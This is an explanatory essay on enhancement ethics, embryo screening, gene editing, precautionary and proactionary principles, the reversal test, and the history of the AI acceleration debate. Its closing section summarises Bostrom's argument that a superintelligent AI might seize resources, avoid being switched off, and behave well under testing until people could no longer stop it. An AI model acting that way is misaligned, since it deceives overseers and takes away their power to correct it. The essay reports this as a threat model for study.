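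Fukuyama also argues that good and bad traits are linked. People who never felt jealousy would never feel love, he writes, and people without aggression couldn't defend themselves. Changing one trait will therefore change others in ways that nobody can foresee.

Buchanan thinks this gives evolution too much credit. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, whether or not it makes them happy or kind, and many parts of an organism can change without upsetting the rest. There is some genetic evidence for each side. People with two broken copies of the CCR5 gene resist most strains of HIV but are more likely to fall seriously ill from West Nile virus. But some people have a mutation that keeps their cholesterol very low for life, with no apparent harm. It is therefore sensible to test each change separately, and to be especially wary of changing traits that nobody understands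 well.

### Habermas on the designed child

Suuronen distinguishes two kinds of bioconservative. Fukuyama defends a human nature that he thinks has a biological basis. Habermas, like the political theorist Hannah Arendt before him, defends the conditions under which people can live together as free equals, and claims no knowledge of a fixed human essence. His argument, from a book published in English in 2003, is about parents who choose their child's genes:

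1. To live as a free and equal person, you have to be able to see yourself as the author of your own life.
2. Parents who enhance a child's genes build their own intentions into that child's body, where the child can neither argue with them nor undo them.
3. Such a child may therefore be unable to see herself as the author of her life, or as her parents' equal.

A girl whose parents make her practise the violin for three hours a day can tell them at fifteen that they were wrong and stop playing. But if they had also chosen her genes for a musical ear, she would still have the ear and know that they had chosen it for her. Habermas makes an exception for choosing genes to prevent serious disease, because parents can safely assume that the child would have agreed.

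Bostrom answers that Clara has as much choice as she would have had if chance had picked her genes, and probably more, since health and talent give her more options than they take away. He argues that if playing Mozart to pregnant women made their children musical, nobody would ban it for fear that the children would feel programmed. Critics in the 1970s similarly predicted that children would suffer psychological damage on learning that they came from a test tube, but this proved false. Bostrom suspected that such objections reflected a bias in favour of whatever already exists, and later helped devise a "reversal test" to detect it.

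Several recent critics accuse Habermas of exaggerating what genes do. Wienmeister (2022) replies in *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* that they have misread him. Wienmeister reads Habermas as asking what kind of beings we want to understand ourselves as, rather than predicting how genes will shape a personality. On this reading, the answer to his question doesn't depend on how strongly any gene affects a trait.

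This defence answers the geneticists but weakens Habermas's case for restrictions. If he is no longer predicting harm to Clara, a parent who would rather have a musical child can answer his question differently. His exception for disease is also wider than he intended. If parents may assume a child would agree to avoid a serious illness, it is hard to see why they may not assume she would agree to a better memory.

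The argument is even weaker when parents select an embryo instead of altering one. If Clara's parents had picked another embryo, Clara would never have existed, so she can hardly complain that they should have left her as she was. The Australian philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have good moral reason to select. He thinks they should choose, from the children they could have, the one whose life they can expect to go best, and should consider genes for intelligence as well as disease. He calls this principle procreative beneficence.

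### Sandel on giftedness

The political philosopher Michael Sandel, who served on Kass's council, also rejects the argument from autonomy. Sandel (2004), in *The Case Against Perfection*, points out that no child chooses her own genes, so the alternative to a designed child is one "at the mercy of the genetic lottery". Nor can concern for a child's autonomy explain why people feel uneasy about adults who enhance themselves. Sandel also sets aside objections about safety and fairness, because better science and public subsidies could meet them. His own argument is meant to apply even when an enhancement is safe, available to all and freely chosen:

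1. Recognising that our talents are largely unearned gifts makes us humbler, less inclined to blame people for what they lack, and readier to share with the unlucky.
2. Enhancement expresses and strengthens a wish to master everything, which weakens that recognition.
3. There is therefore a reason against enhancement even when nobody is harmed or coerced.

He gives the example of a basketball coach, who today can blame a player for standing in the wrong place but in an age of enhancement might blame him for being too short. He also argues that people share risks through insurance because they don't know who will fall ill. If they could learn this from genetic tests, the healthy would leave the pool and everyone else's premiums would rise sharply.

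Sandel accepts that designing a child resembles hiring tutors and tennis coaches to perfect one, which many people regard as good parenting. He concludes that something is wrong with that kind of parenting too. His position is consistent, but it is a poor basis for banning the design of children, because the same objection applies to tutoring and coaching, which hardly anyone wants to ban.

Harris challenges Sandel's distinction between healing, which Sandel says honours nature, and enhancing. A vaccine gives a healthy child an immunity that no human has naturally, but we don't accuse her parents of arrogance. Buchanan replies to Sandel that wanting to improve something isn't the same as wanting to control everything, and that a parent could choose one genetic improvement and remain open to surprise about the rest of the child.

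The claim about sharing has another difficulty. A child whose parents bought her a talent did nothing to earn it, so she is as lucky as a child born with one, and a child whose parents couldn't pay is unlucky in the same way. The enhanced child would have the same reason to share her good fortune as a gifted person has now. Sandel could answer that people will forget they were lucky, as rich heirs sometimes do. That is plausible, but he offers little evidence for it.

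Sandel argues against liberal eugenics, whose defenders hold that the old eugenics was wrong because states coerced people and sacrificed the weak, and that parents may therefore choose their children's traits as long as the state stays neutral. He finds support for some version of this view in both the libertarian Robert Nozick and John Rawls, the leading American liberal philosopher, who disagreed about much else in politics. He answers that a sperm bank that recruits tall graduates to meet customer demand is practising eugenics just as much as one that set out to breed from Nobel laureates.

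### Who was on each side

The cautious coalition was at least as mixed. Hughes (2006) called the religious right its backbone but also counted radical ecologists and the environmental writer Bill McKibben as members. The activist Jeremy Rifkin campaigned against cloning from the left. Disability advocates had their own objection. Adrienne Asch, a blind bioethicist who supported abortion rights, argued that parents who reject an embryo because of one trait let that trait stand for the whole child. Her argument counts directly against Savulescu's principle.

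The members of this coalition opposed many of the same technologies, but their reasons often conflicted. A Catholic's objection to destroying embryos does not apply to sorting sperm before conception, but Asch's objection could apply to both. These conflicts limited what they could achieve together. Nearly everyone in the US Congress opposed the birth of cloned children, but no federal ban passed because legislators could not agree whether to also forbid cloning embryos for research.

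Transhumanists were less varied politically at first. Hughes wrote that most of them had until recently been libertarians, who paid little attention to equality, and he wanted transhumanists to pay more attention to it. In *Transhumanism*, his reply to Fukuyama's article, Bostrom joked that the movement's only real danger was that people on both the left and the right might prefer it to Fukuyama's alternative.

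### What parents can buy now

For most of this debate nobody could select a child for intelligence, but companies now sell a weak form of that service. A clinic creates several embryos by IVF, removes a few cells from each and reads the DNA. A computer then adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants into a "polygenic score" for each trait, and the parents use the scores to choose which embryo to transfer.

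In 2025 the American company Orchid charged $2,500 an embryo for a report that focused on disease. Nucleus Genomics began offering a $5,999 package that let parents compare up to 20 embryos on traits including height, eye colour and predicted IQ. Another company, Herasight, charged as much as $50,000.

How much parents gain depends on how well the score predicts differences between siblings. Suppose a score accounts for a tenth of the variation in IQ across the population. About half of that variation occurs between siblings, so the predicted IQs of one couple's embryos have a standard deviation of 15 × √0.05, or about 3.4 points. The best of five embryos averages 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of about 3.9 points. Ten embryos would raise the gain only to about 5.2 points, and many patients never have ten.

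In 2019 the geneticist Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated that choosing embryos by the genetic scores then available would add an average of about 2.5 IQ points, or 2.5 centimetres of height. In large families with grown children, they found that the child with the highest score for height usually wasn't the tallest. *The Guardian* reported in 2024 that one company told customers to expect more than six IQ points from the best of ten embryos. Siblings differ by about 12 points on average. A gain of six points would require a score that accounts for about 14% of the variation in IQ. That is conceivable, since scores have improved since 2019, but a score that works well among strangers often works less well among siblings, because it partly reflects the effect of growing up in a particular kind of family. Most scores are also less accurate for people without European ancestry.

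The case for screening embryos against disease is stronger, though companies can overstate it. Choosing the lowest-risk embryo of five might cut the risk of schizophrenia by about half. Since about one person in a hundred develops it, that would spare roughly one child in 200. A couple with a strong family history could gain much more.

American federal law doesn't restrict which traits parents may select. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved, and may not use polygenic scores to choose among embryos. But late in 2025 some British patients were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to an American company for ranking. The European Society of Human Genetics has called choosing embryos by polygenic score "unproven" and "unethical", and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 against offering it.

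These numbers suggest that embryo screening is unlikely to create the separate class of superior people that Fukuyama feared. They are less relevant to Habermas's concern about parents' expectations. A child whose parents paid thousands of dollars for an embryo with a high intelligence score may grow up under those expectations even if the score predicted almost nothing, because the pressure comes from what the parents believe they bought.

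### Heritable editing

Editing an embryo's genes could in principle do more than screening, since it isn't limited to variants that the parents carry. It is also riskier, because the editing tool may cut DNA in the wrong place or change only some of the cells, and the child may pass any mistake on to descendants.

The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in November 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited. He had tried to disable the gene CCR5 to protect them from HIV, although doctors already had safe ways to prevent infection at conception. His edits did not reproduce the natural mutation that makes some people resistant to the virus. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

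Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo, and that none explicitly permitted it. In the United States, Congress has used annual spending bills since 2015 to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to attempt such a pregnancy.

Private investors have nevertheless become interested. In 2025 a San Francisco company called Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether heritable editing could safely prevent disease, and a New York company, Manhattan Genomics, pursued a similar aim. Preventive promised not to attempt pregnancies unless its research showed that editing was safe. That May, three organizations representing gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable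 editing.

Unlike Kass and Sandel, these professional bodies objected mostly on grounds of safety and evidence. Wienmeister reports that the German Ethics Council also asked for a moratorium in 2019, but found no "categorical inviolability of the human germline". Solving the safety problems would remove much of the professional objection but not the bioconservative one. A transhumanist could support the moratorium too, since Bostrom's case for enhancing children assumes safe and effective methods.

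### Has the opposition changed?

The Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković, who writes as a supporter of transhumanism, argues in *The penalty of Adams* (2026) that the resistance of Kass and Fukuyama is "mostly over" and that a different and possibly more powerful hostility has replaced it. He cites two books as evidence. In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the critic Adam Kirsch treats transhumanists and radical environmentalists as two movements that look forward to a world without human beings. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker attacks Silicon Valley billionaires and their plans for superintelligence and space settlement.

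Ćirković is right that the targets have shifted. Kass worried about what biotechnology would do to procreation, whereas Becker worries more about rich men who use visions of the future to justify their power. Becker's complaint would still apply if nobody ever altered a human gene. But two books are weak evidence that one opposition has replaced another, especially in a review that calls one of them intellectually and morally bankrupt.

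Some of Ćirković's details suggest continuity. In 2005, Bostrom listed McKibben among the leading bioconservatives, and Ćirković names him among the ecological extremists Kirsch identifies. Ćirković also criticises Kirsch for treating present-day humanity as something stable that people ought to preserve, much as transhumanists used to criticise Fukuyama. He concedes that the older bioconservative challenge arguably still slows the development of new technologies.

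Religious objections have persisted. In February 2024 Alabama's supreme court ruled that frozen embryos count as children under the state's wrongful-death law, and four months later the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, passed a resolution criticising IVF as commonly practised. Both concern the fate of embryos more than enhancement, but any company that creates ten embryos to use one will face the same objection. A new group of critics seems to have joined the old ones, and to care more about who owns the technology than about what it does to human nature.

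## Should the burden of proof fall on change or on keeping things as they are?

Much of the argument over enhancement was about who bore the burden of proof, which matters most when evidence is thin. If nobody can show whether a new food additive is harmful, a regulator will keep it off the market if the manufacturer has to prove it safe, but allow it if critics have to prove it harmful.

The weight of the burden also matters. A manufacturer who has to show that an additive is probably safe can do so with a few good trials, but no number of trials could prove that it will never harm anyone.

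### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle holds that the possibility of serious harm can justify restricting an activity before anyone has proved that it is harmful. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it.

The best-known weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. They agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to put off "cost-effective measures" to protect the environment. A government may still decline to act because the damage would be minor or the remedy too expensive.

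A much stronger version came from a group of scientists, officials, lawyers and environmental activists who met in Racine, Wisconsin, in January 1998. Their *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle* (1998) called for precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm" to health or the environment, and put the burden of proof on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". It did not require the harm to be serious or irreversible, or the precautions to be cost-effective.

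Suppose early tests suggest a new pesticide may harm bees, and farmers could cheaply avoid spraying it while crops are in flower. Under the Rio version, a government can't reject that precaution just because the tests are inconclusive. Under the Wingspread version, the manufacturer has to show the pesticide is safe, so inconclusive tests count against the pesticide.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards the weak version of the precautionary principle as a truism, though a useful one. People buy smoke alarms without being certain there will be a fire, yet in a 1998 poll nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem.

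### Sunstein's objection

The strong version is another matter. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that it gives no guidance at all:

1. The strong principle forbids any step that might seriously harm health or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative.
2. In most difficult cases, restricting a technology might cause such harm, and so might leaving it alone.
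3. The principle therefore forbids restriction, inaction and everything in between.

Long trials protect patients from bad drugs but also keep good drugs from patients who need them. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2001 American officials considered lowering the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would cost more than $200 million a year and save between 5 and 112 lives, or roughly $2 million to $40 million for each life. The stricter limit, which looks like the cautious choice, could also have put people at risk. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency said that the cost of removing arsenic had already forced some water companies to close, and that their customers had dug wells with even worse water.

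Sunstein thinks people find the precautionary principle helpful only because they notice some risks and overlook others. They feel losses more keenly than gains they never had, assume that nature is benign, and worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. For example, Europeans have been more cautious than Americans about hormones in beef but less cautious about mad cow disease, so neither group is simply more cautious than the other.

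Noah Sachs, another legal scholar, defends the strong version in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*. He replies that it makes firms investigate their products before anyone gets hurt, but doesn't require them to eliminate all risk or ignore trade-offs. The Wingspread group had also asked decision-makers to examine every alternative, including doing nothing.

Sachs is right that a burden of proof need not paralyse anyone. A rule that keeps each new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is reasonably safe always gives a definite answer. However, the rule treats a death from a bad drug as worse than a death from the lack of a good one. That may be defensible, but calling the rule a precaution doesn't justify treating the deaths differently, since allowing drugs sooner is also a precaution against deaths.

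Sunstein later proposed two narrower principles. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should pay to keep the ability to prevent it later, much as an investor pays for an option. A government that doesn't know whether a forest contains anything worth protecting could pay to postpone logging for five years, then allow it if researchers find nothing. Economists have formal models of when such a delay is worthwhile. His other principle is to take special precautions against the worst case if it would be catastrophic.

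This repair removes many of the paralysing cases, because most risks are neither catastrophic nor irreversible. It can't settle cases where both choices risk catastrophe. Someone who fears a reactor accident and someone who fears climate change can both appeal to the catastrophe principle, so they have to compare how likely and how bad each disaster is.

"Irreversible" is also ambiguous, since in one sense every loss is irreversible. In *Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2010) distinguishes losing the flexibility to choose differently later from losing something unique. The extinction of a species can involve both. When a patient dies waiting for a drug, the loss is unique and permanent, but society can still approve the drug later.

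### The proactionary principle

Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, wanted to reverse the burden of proof. He drafted *The Proactionary Principle* after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. He argues that people's freedom to innovate is so valuable to humanity that anyone who wants to restrict it must justify doing so. He also argues that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, we would have no chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays.

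The revised text, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), is more cautious than its reputation suggests. Under the principle, decision-makers should account for losses from restrictions and missed opportunities as fully as for direct harms, and judge natural and technological risks by the same standard. They should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones. They may restrict an activity if the possible harm is severe and reasonably probable, but only in proportion to the harm, and they should set a date to review the decision.

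Sunstein's objection applies here too. If waste from a new factory kills the oysters downstream, the oyster farmer can't continue her experiments, so leaving the factory open restricts her freedom to innovate just as closing it would restrict the owner's. The value of innovation therefore can't explain why the farmer should have to prove her case and the factory owner shouldn't. In reply, More could argue that the law should be slow to forbid things, but a law that lets the factory pollute her water also limits what she can do.

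Leaded petrol is a harder test, because in 1925 the benefits of the additive were well known while the slow poisoning of the public was still hypothetical. A regulator who dealt with proven threats first would probably have let sales resume, as the authorities did. But More also asks for disinterested experts and a later review. Leaded petrol got little of either for forty years, and might have disappeared much sooner with both.

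More's priorities can also conflict. He ranks immediate threats above distant ones, more certain threats above less certain ones, and irreversible effects above temporary ones. When chemists first warned about the ozone layer, the threat was distant, uncertain and potentially very long-lasting, so the first two rules gave it low priority and the third gave it high priority. A regulator could also read More's condition that a harm be reasonably probable as a reason to ignore a one-in-100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths, which Sunstein thinks deserves very serious attention.

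Max More usually prefers compensation and repair to prohibition. This works well when the victims survive, can show who harmed them, and can sue a company with enough money to pay. If any of these conditions fails, the innovator keeps the gains and other people bear the losses. Holbrook and Briggle (2013) observe in *Knowing and acting* that how much knowledge people demand before acting tends to depend on what they stand to gain or lose. A company that profits from fossil fuels wants to start soon and fix problems along the way, while neighbours who fear for their water want answers first.

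Rio's weak version and More's principle are closer than their supporters suggest. Both allow restrictions before the science is certain and require that the benefits justify the drawbacks. A careful official could usually reach the same decision under either. They differ most when there is too little evidence to weigh benefits against drawbacks, and the official has to rely on a presumption.

### Status quo bias

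A presumption in favour of the status quo may be wise, but it may also be a mistake that people make without noticing. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it keeps things as they are.

One of their examples comes from three economists, Raymond Hartman, Michael Doane and Chi-Keung Woo, who surveyed electricity customers in California. One group of customers had a much more reliable supply than the other. The economists asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price, and told customers which one they already had. Among customers with the reliable supply, 60.2% chose to keep it, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Among customers with the unreliable supply, 58.3% chose to keep it, and only 5.8% chose the reliable one.

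If people had considered only reliability and price, the two groups should have made much more similar choices. Some of the gap may have arisen because people with a reliable supply had bought more equipment that depends on it. That can't explain the result of an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar and then offered to swap them. About 90% kept what they had, when about half should have wanted to trade. The students may have grown fond of their mugs, but fondness is unlikely to explain why people would choose to keep an unreliable power supply.

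These experiments show that the bias is common, but they don't show that any particular opponent of a technology has it. Enthusiasts may have the opposite bias, in favour of new things. Bostrom and Ord therefore wanted a way to tell a biased judgement from a sound one.

### The reversal test

Their example is a safe, affordable treatment that would make people more intelligent. Critics fear that cleverer people would invent worse weapons, compete more fiercely or get bored more easily. The test goes as follows:

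1. Find someone who thinks that raising average intelligence a little would make the world worse.
2. Ask her whether lowering it a little would make the world better.
3. If she says that this would make the world worse too, she is committed to thinking that today's level is better than any level slightly above or below it.
4. Few levels can be the best in their neighbourhood, so it would be a surprising coincidence if today's level happened to be one of them. She owes an explanation.
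5. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

The test moves the burden of proof onto anyone who rejects change in both directions, but it doesn't prove that more intelligence would be good. Someone who welcomes change in one direction passes easily. Bostrom and Ord accept that Sandel may pass, since he objects to ambitious parenting as well as to designed children.

They are less satisfied with the bioethics council that Kass chaired. Its members had many worries about much longer lives, but wrote that they would not favour shortening the lives people have now. The council also denied that the present lifespan was ideal, but never explained why lengthening or shortening it would make things worse.

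The test works best for small changes. A very large increase could overshoot the best level, so a person can reject both a large increase and a large decrease without contradicting themselves. The test also concerns only consequences, so asking whether intelligence is at its best level doesn't answer the objection that editing embryos violates a child's rights.

### The double reversal test

A critic might answer that any change, up or down, would be disruptive. Bostrom and Ord devised a second test to deal with replies of that kind. Putting numbers on their story makes it easier to follow:

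1. Average IQ is 100. A poison that nobody can remove gets into the water supply and will lower it to 95. A safe gene therapy would permanently add 5 points. Should people take it? Almost everyone would say yes, and the average stays at 100.
2. Years later, the poison begins to disappear. If people do nothing, their brains will recover and the average will rise to 105. Should they put more poison in the water to keep it at 100? Almost everyone would say no.
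3. People would then have an average IQ of 105, which is where they would have been if they had taken the therapy without any poison. If that outcome is good in the story, there is a strong case for thinking that it would be good now.

In the story, "status quo" can mean either the present level of intelligence, which people protect by taking the therapy, or whatever happens if nobody interferes, which they protect by leaving the water alone. Someone who only wanted to keep intelligence at its familiar level would want the poison put back in the water.

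The second step is flawed because most people would refuse to poison a water supply whatever they thought about intelligence. Their refusal doesn't show that they prefer an average of 105. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cases may differ morally in this way, but say they are concerned only with consequences. It would be fairer to ask whether people should be glad or sorry that the poison is disappearing. Most of us would be glad, which supports Bostrom and Ord's conclusion.

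### Good reasons for rejecting both directions

People can often explain why the present level is best, or why moving away from it isn't worthwhile.

The simplest explanation for why a trait's current level might be best is that something has already adjusted it. Evolution probably keeps the human heart at about the right size for the body, because people with much larger or smaller hearts tended to die young. This argument is weaker for intelligence. Scarce food and the danger of giving birth to babies with large heads used to count against larger brains, but both problems are less severe today.

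Transition costs can justify staying put even when another arrangement would be better. The United States might reasonably decide that switching to metric units isn't worth replacing every road sign and tool, even though few people doubt that metric is easier to use. Bostrom and Ord apply the same reasoning to making everybody four inches taller, which would require new clothes, cars and doorways for no obvious gain. The argument is weaker against raising intelligence, because the benefits would continue after the one-time costs of the transition.

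Risk is a good reason to keep things as they are if a change could do much more harm than good. Uncertainty alone isn't enough, because the unforeseen effects could be good. Bostrom and Ord imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. Its members could have listed the dangers but could hardly have imagined music or medicine. The example is a fair reply to anyone who counts only the unknown harms, but it is less persuasive about harms that would kill everyone.

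Fairness is a more complicated reason. If only the rich could buy the treatment, inequality would grow. Bostrom and Ord ask whether it would then be better if the rich suffered slight brain damage, since that would reduce inequality. Anyone who says no cares about more than equality, and has to explain why the harm to equality outweighs the benefits of the treatment. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test fails for a person in the middle. In a village where everyone is equally well off, making one villager either better or worse off creates inequality, so her present position is the best one for equality.

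### Cohen's case for existing things

G. A. Cohen, a socialist who spent most of his career arguing for equality, offered a deeper reply. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends a bias towards keeping valuable things even when we could replace them with something more valuable. Suppose that a museum could make a slightly better statue by melting down a fine one. He reasons roughly as follows:

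1. A fine statue is valuable in itself, not merely as a way of producing something else.
2. Anyone who would happily melt it down for a slightly better one treats it as a mere container for beauty.
3. We therefore have a reason to keep the statue, even though the replacement would be better.

Cohen distinguishes "particular value", which a thing has as the particular thing it is, from "personal value", which depends on a relationship, as when a woman keeps her wedding dress although she could buy a finer one. He thinks both give us reason to preserve human beings roughly as they are. Even if geneticists could eliminate envy, he would not want to remove all our bad features, because they are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish.

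If Cohen is right, a person can reasonably want to keep the present state of things without showing that it is the best available. She can concede to Bostrom and Ord that more intelligence would be better and less would be worse, but maintain that neither fact settles what to do with the people who exist. Jacob Nebel goes further, arguing in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* that a preference for the status quo can be fully rational, and that a reason to conserve existing valuable things may justify it.

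Nebel also found problems with Cohen's version. A sandcastle may be beautiful, but nobody has a duty to protect it from the tide for ever. In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) imagines that All Souls, the ancient Oxford college that was Cohen's favourite example, becomes a Christian rock label, among other things, and that its fellows could then undo the changes. Cohen would surely want the old college back, but his principle gives the fellows some reason to keep the label, since it now exists and may have some value.

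Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, accept much of Cohen's view but deny that it rules out enhancement. They point out that Cohen allowed other values to outweigh his conservative bias, and thought justice always did. He also held that nobody should be worse off through bad luck, and being born with less talent than others is bad luck. His egalitarianism may therefore favour some genetic enhancements.

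Some enhancements also conserve what we value. A drug that kept a 72-year-old's memory and hearing intact for another thirty years would go beyond normal health, but it would preserve a particular person. Pugh and his colleagues imagine Charles, whose envy is ruining his marriage. He takes a drug to reduce the envy and save the marriage, which he values much more.

Pugh and colleagues' third reply is that improving something differs from replacing it. A man who leaves his wife for someone more charming shows that he regarded her as replaceable, but a wife who helps her husband become less envious does not. Similarly, All Souls kept its identity when it installed plumbing and electricity, but a glass tower in the middle of its main quadrangle would be a different kind of change, even if it were built gradually over a century. They call changes like the plumbing "organic" because they keep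 enough continuity with a thing's history, though they admit they can't define the term precisely.

These replies defeat the case for a general ban on enhancement, but much of Cohen's argument survives. If sudden, radical changes are the most likely to break continuity with the past, then someone who wants to enhance humanity has a reason to proceed carefully, even if every step is safe and the result is better.

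### The speed of AI progress

The reversal test applies to any quantity that could be higher or lower, including the speed at which the most capable AI systems improve. Suppose a government adviser opposes a tax that would slow progress by a tenth, because it would delay new medicines. He also opposes a subsidy that would speed it up by a tenth, because people would have less time to test each system and adapt to it. Both objections are sensible, but together they commit him to thinking that today's speed is about right.

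It would be a remarkable coincidence if the current speed of AI progress were the best one for humanity. That speed depends on how much investors will spend, how many chips factories can make, and how hard companies and countries compete, and none of these groups is trying to find the best speed for humanity. Nothing has adjusted the speed of AI progress the way natural selection adjusted the size of the heart over millions of years.

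A good way to check for bias is to ask Daniel what he thought of the speed of progress two years ago. If he thought it was about right then, and still does although progress is now much faster, his idea of the best speed seems to follow the current speed. He could answer that testing has improved and people can now cope with faster progress, but he would need evidence.

The present speed of progress, which Daniel defends, is itself a rapid change that he has become used to. If it continues, AI systems, and probably many jobs, will keep changing, so a person who wanted to preserve today's society might prefer no further progress at all.

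The double reversal test is less revealing here. Suppose an earthquake damages chip factories and would slow AI progress to 80% of its present speed, but a subsidy raises it by a quarter, back to 100%. When the factories reopen, progress will run at 125% unless the government ends the subsidy. Daniel can consistently support the subsidy and then end it. Ending a subsidy is nothing like poisoning a water supply, so having to do it doesn't count against his position. He still has to explain why 100% is better than 125% or 80%.

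His most promising defence is the risk of irreversible harm. Suppose that society loses one unit of welfare for each year of a mistake. If people go too slowly, they notice after two years and speed up, having lost two units. If they go too fast and cause permanent damage, they lose a unit every year for, say, forty years. On these invented numbers, going faster is the better bet only if there is more than about a 95% chance that going slower is the mistake. The exact figure means little, but the asymmetry is real, and it would be larger still if the damage were human extinction.

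This defence supports Daniel's opposition to the subsidy, but not his opposition to the tax. If going too fast is much harder to correct than going too slowly, and he doesn't know the best speed, he has a reason to prefer a slower speed than today's.

To reject the tax as well, Daniel has to show that slowing down would also do lasting harm. He might argue that a hostile country would gain a permanent lead, or that a temporary restriction would become impossible to repeal. The deaths of patients during a delay also count heavily against slowing down, but unlike a rival's permanent lead, they don't usually take away a society's ability to speed up later. Whether a rival would gain such a lead depends on other countries' chips, money and intentions, and Daniel can look for evidence about these without presuming that today's speed is right.

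## How did the AI debate come to be told as speed against caution?

Most arguments about AI policy now start from the question of how fast AI should advance, and the press divides people into those who want to accelerate and those who want to slow down. In the 1990s, the forerunners of both groups belonged to one small movement, and nearly all its members wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

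### The extropians

Max More, who later drafted the Proactionary Principle, co-founded the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. "Extropy" was the founders' word for the opposite of entropy. Extropians hoped for boundless growth in intelligence, wealth and lifespan, and expected free markets to produce it without anyone directing it. From 1991 they argued on an email list, which Nick Bostrom and a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky later joined.

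The Extropians' ideas about AI were older than their movement. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) traces them to the computer scientist John McCarthy, who argued in 1961 that machines would eventually solve the most complex problems. A few years later, the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine able to improve itself would set off an "intelligence explosion". Extropians mostly welcomed this prospect.

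Yudkowsky co-founded a non-profit institute in 2000 to bring superintelligence about quickly. He soon came to think that a machine would not be kind just because it was clever, and that nobody knew how to make it kind. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But Yudkowsky kept most of his other extropian beliefs, including that superintelligence is possible and would be enormously powerful. The quarrel between accelerationists and their best-known opponent therefore began among transhumanists who disagreed about what a superintelligent machine would do. Bioconservatives such as Kass had little part in it.

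### Bill Joy's warning

In April 2000 Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*, a magazine that usually celebrated new technology. A conversation with Ray Kurzweil had alarmed him. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, which other states can detect. But Joy thought that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little besides knowledge, and that their products might copy themselves, so one malicious or careless person could do as much harm as an army. He repeated John Leslie's estimate that the risk of human extinction was at least 30%.

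Joy called his remedy "relinquishment". Countries would agree to give up the most dangerous technologies, along with some of the research that led to them, and would check that everyone complied.

Kurzweil shared some of Joy's fears but replied that only a totalitarian state could enforce such a broad ban, and that otherwise the least responsible people would continue the work in secret. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, who studied how people use technology, complained that Joy had left society out of his forecast. Their example was biotechnology, whose companies had looked unstoppable until European shoppers and regulators turned against genetically modified food.

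These two objections are hard to reconcile. Kurzweil thought societies could hardly stop a technology even if they tried, while Brown and Duguid thought societies often hold technologies back without planning to. If Brown and Duguid were right, Joy had less to fear, but his remedy was also more practical than Kurzweil believed.

### *Superintelligence* and the companies it helped inspire

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the most careful case for fearing AI. He argued that a machine's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very capable machine could pursue almost anything. Whatever its goal, it would usually have a better chance of achieving it if it gained resources and avoided being switched off. A superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from ours might therefore take what we need to live, even if it didn't hate anyone. In his best-known example, a machine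 designed to make paperclips turns the Earth into paperclips. Testing might not reveal the danger, because a clever machine would have reason to behave well until people could no longer stop it.

Bostrom wanted humanity to solve the problem of control before building superintelligence, not to give it up forever. He still hoped for the long lives and abundance he had defended against Fukuyama.

The investor Elon Musk recommended the book and wrote that AI was potentially "more dangerous than nukes". The following year Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI, partly because its backers did not trust Google with the technology, according to the news agency AFP's guide to the dispute, *Doomers and boosters* (eNCA, 2026). Dario Amodei later left OpenAI because he felt it took the dangers too lightly, and co-founded Anthropic. So two of the companies now racing to build the most capable AI grew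 out of worries about it. Their founders could argue that someone would build it anyway, so it should be someone careful, but each new company also gave the others a reason to hurry.

### 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark heads, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, but wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general. Thousands signed, including Musk, who started another AI company that year, but no leading laboratory paused.

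The economist Tyler Cowen made the case for going ahead in *Thursday assorted links* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He complained of "Doomer hand-waving" about China and thought American policy was unlikely to change Chinese progress much in the medium term. Open-source AI was also already spreading: "Horse, barn door — live with it!" Kurzweil had raised the same objection to Joy. Someone as frightened as Yudkowsky could accept Cowen's premises and despair, because the argument requires only that a pause would fail, not that AI is safe.

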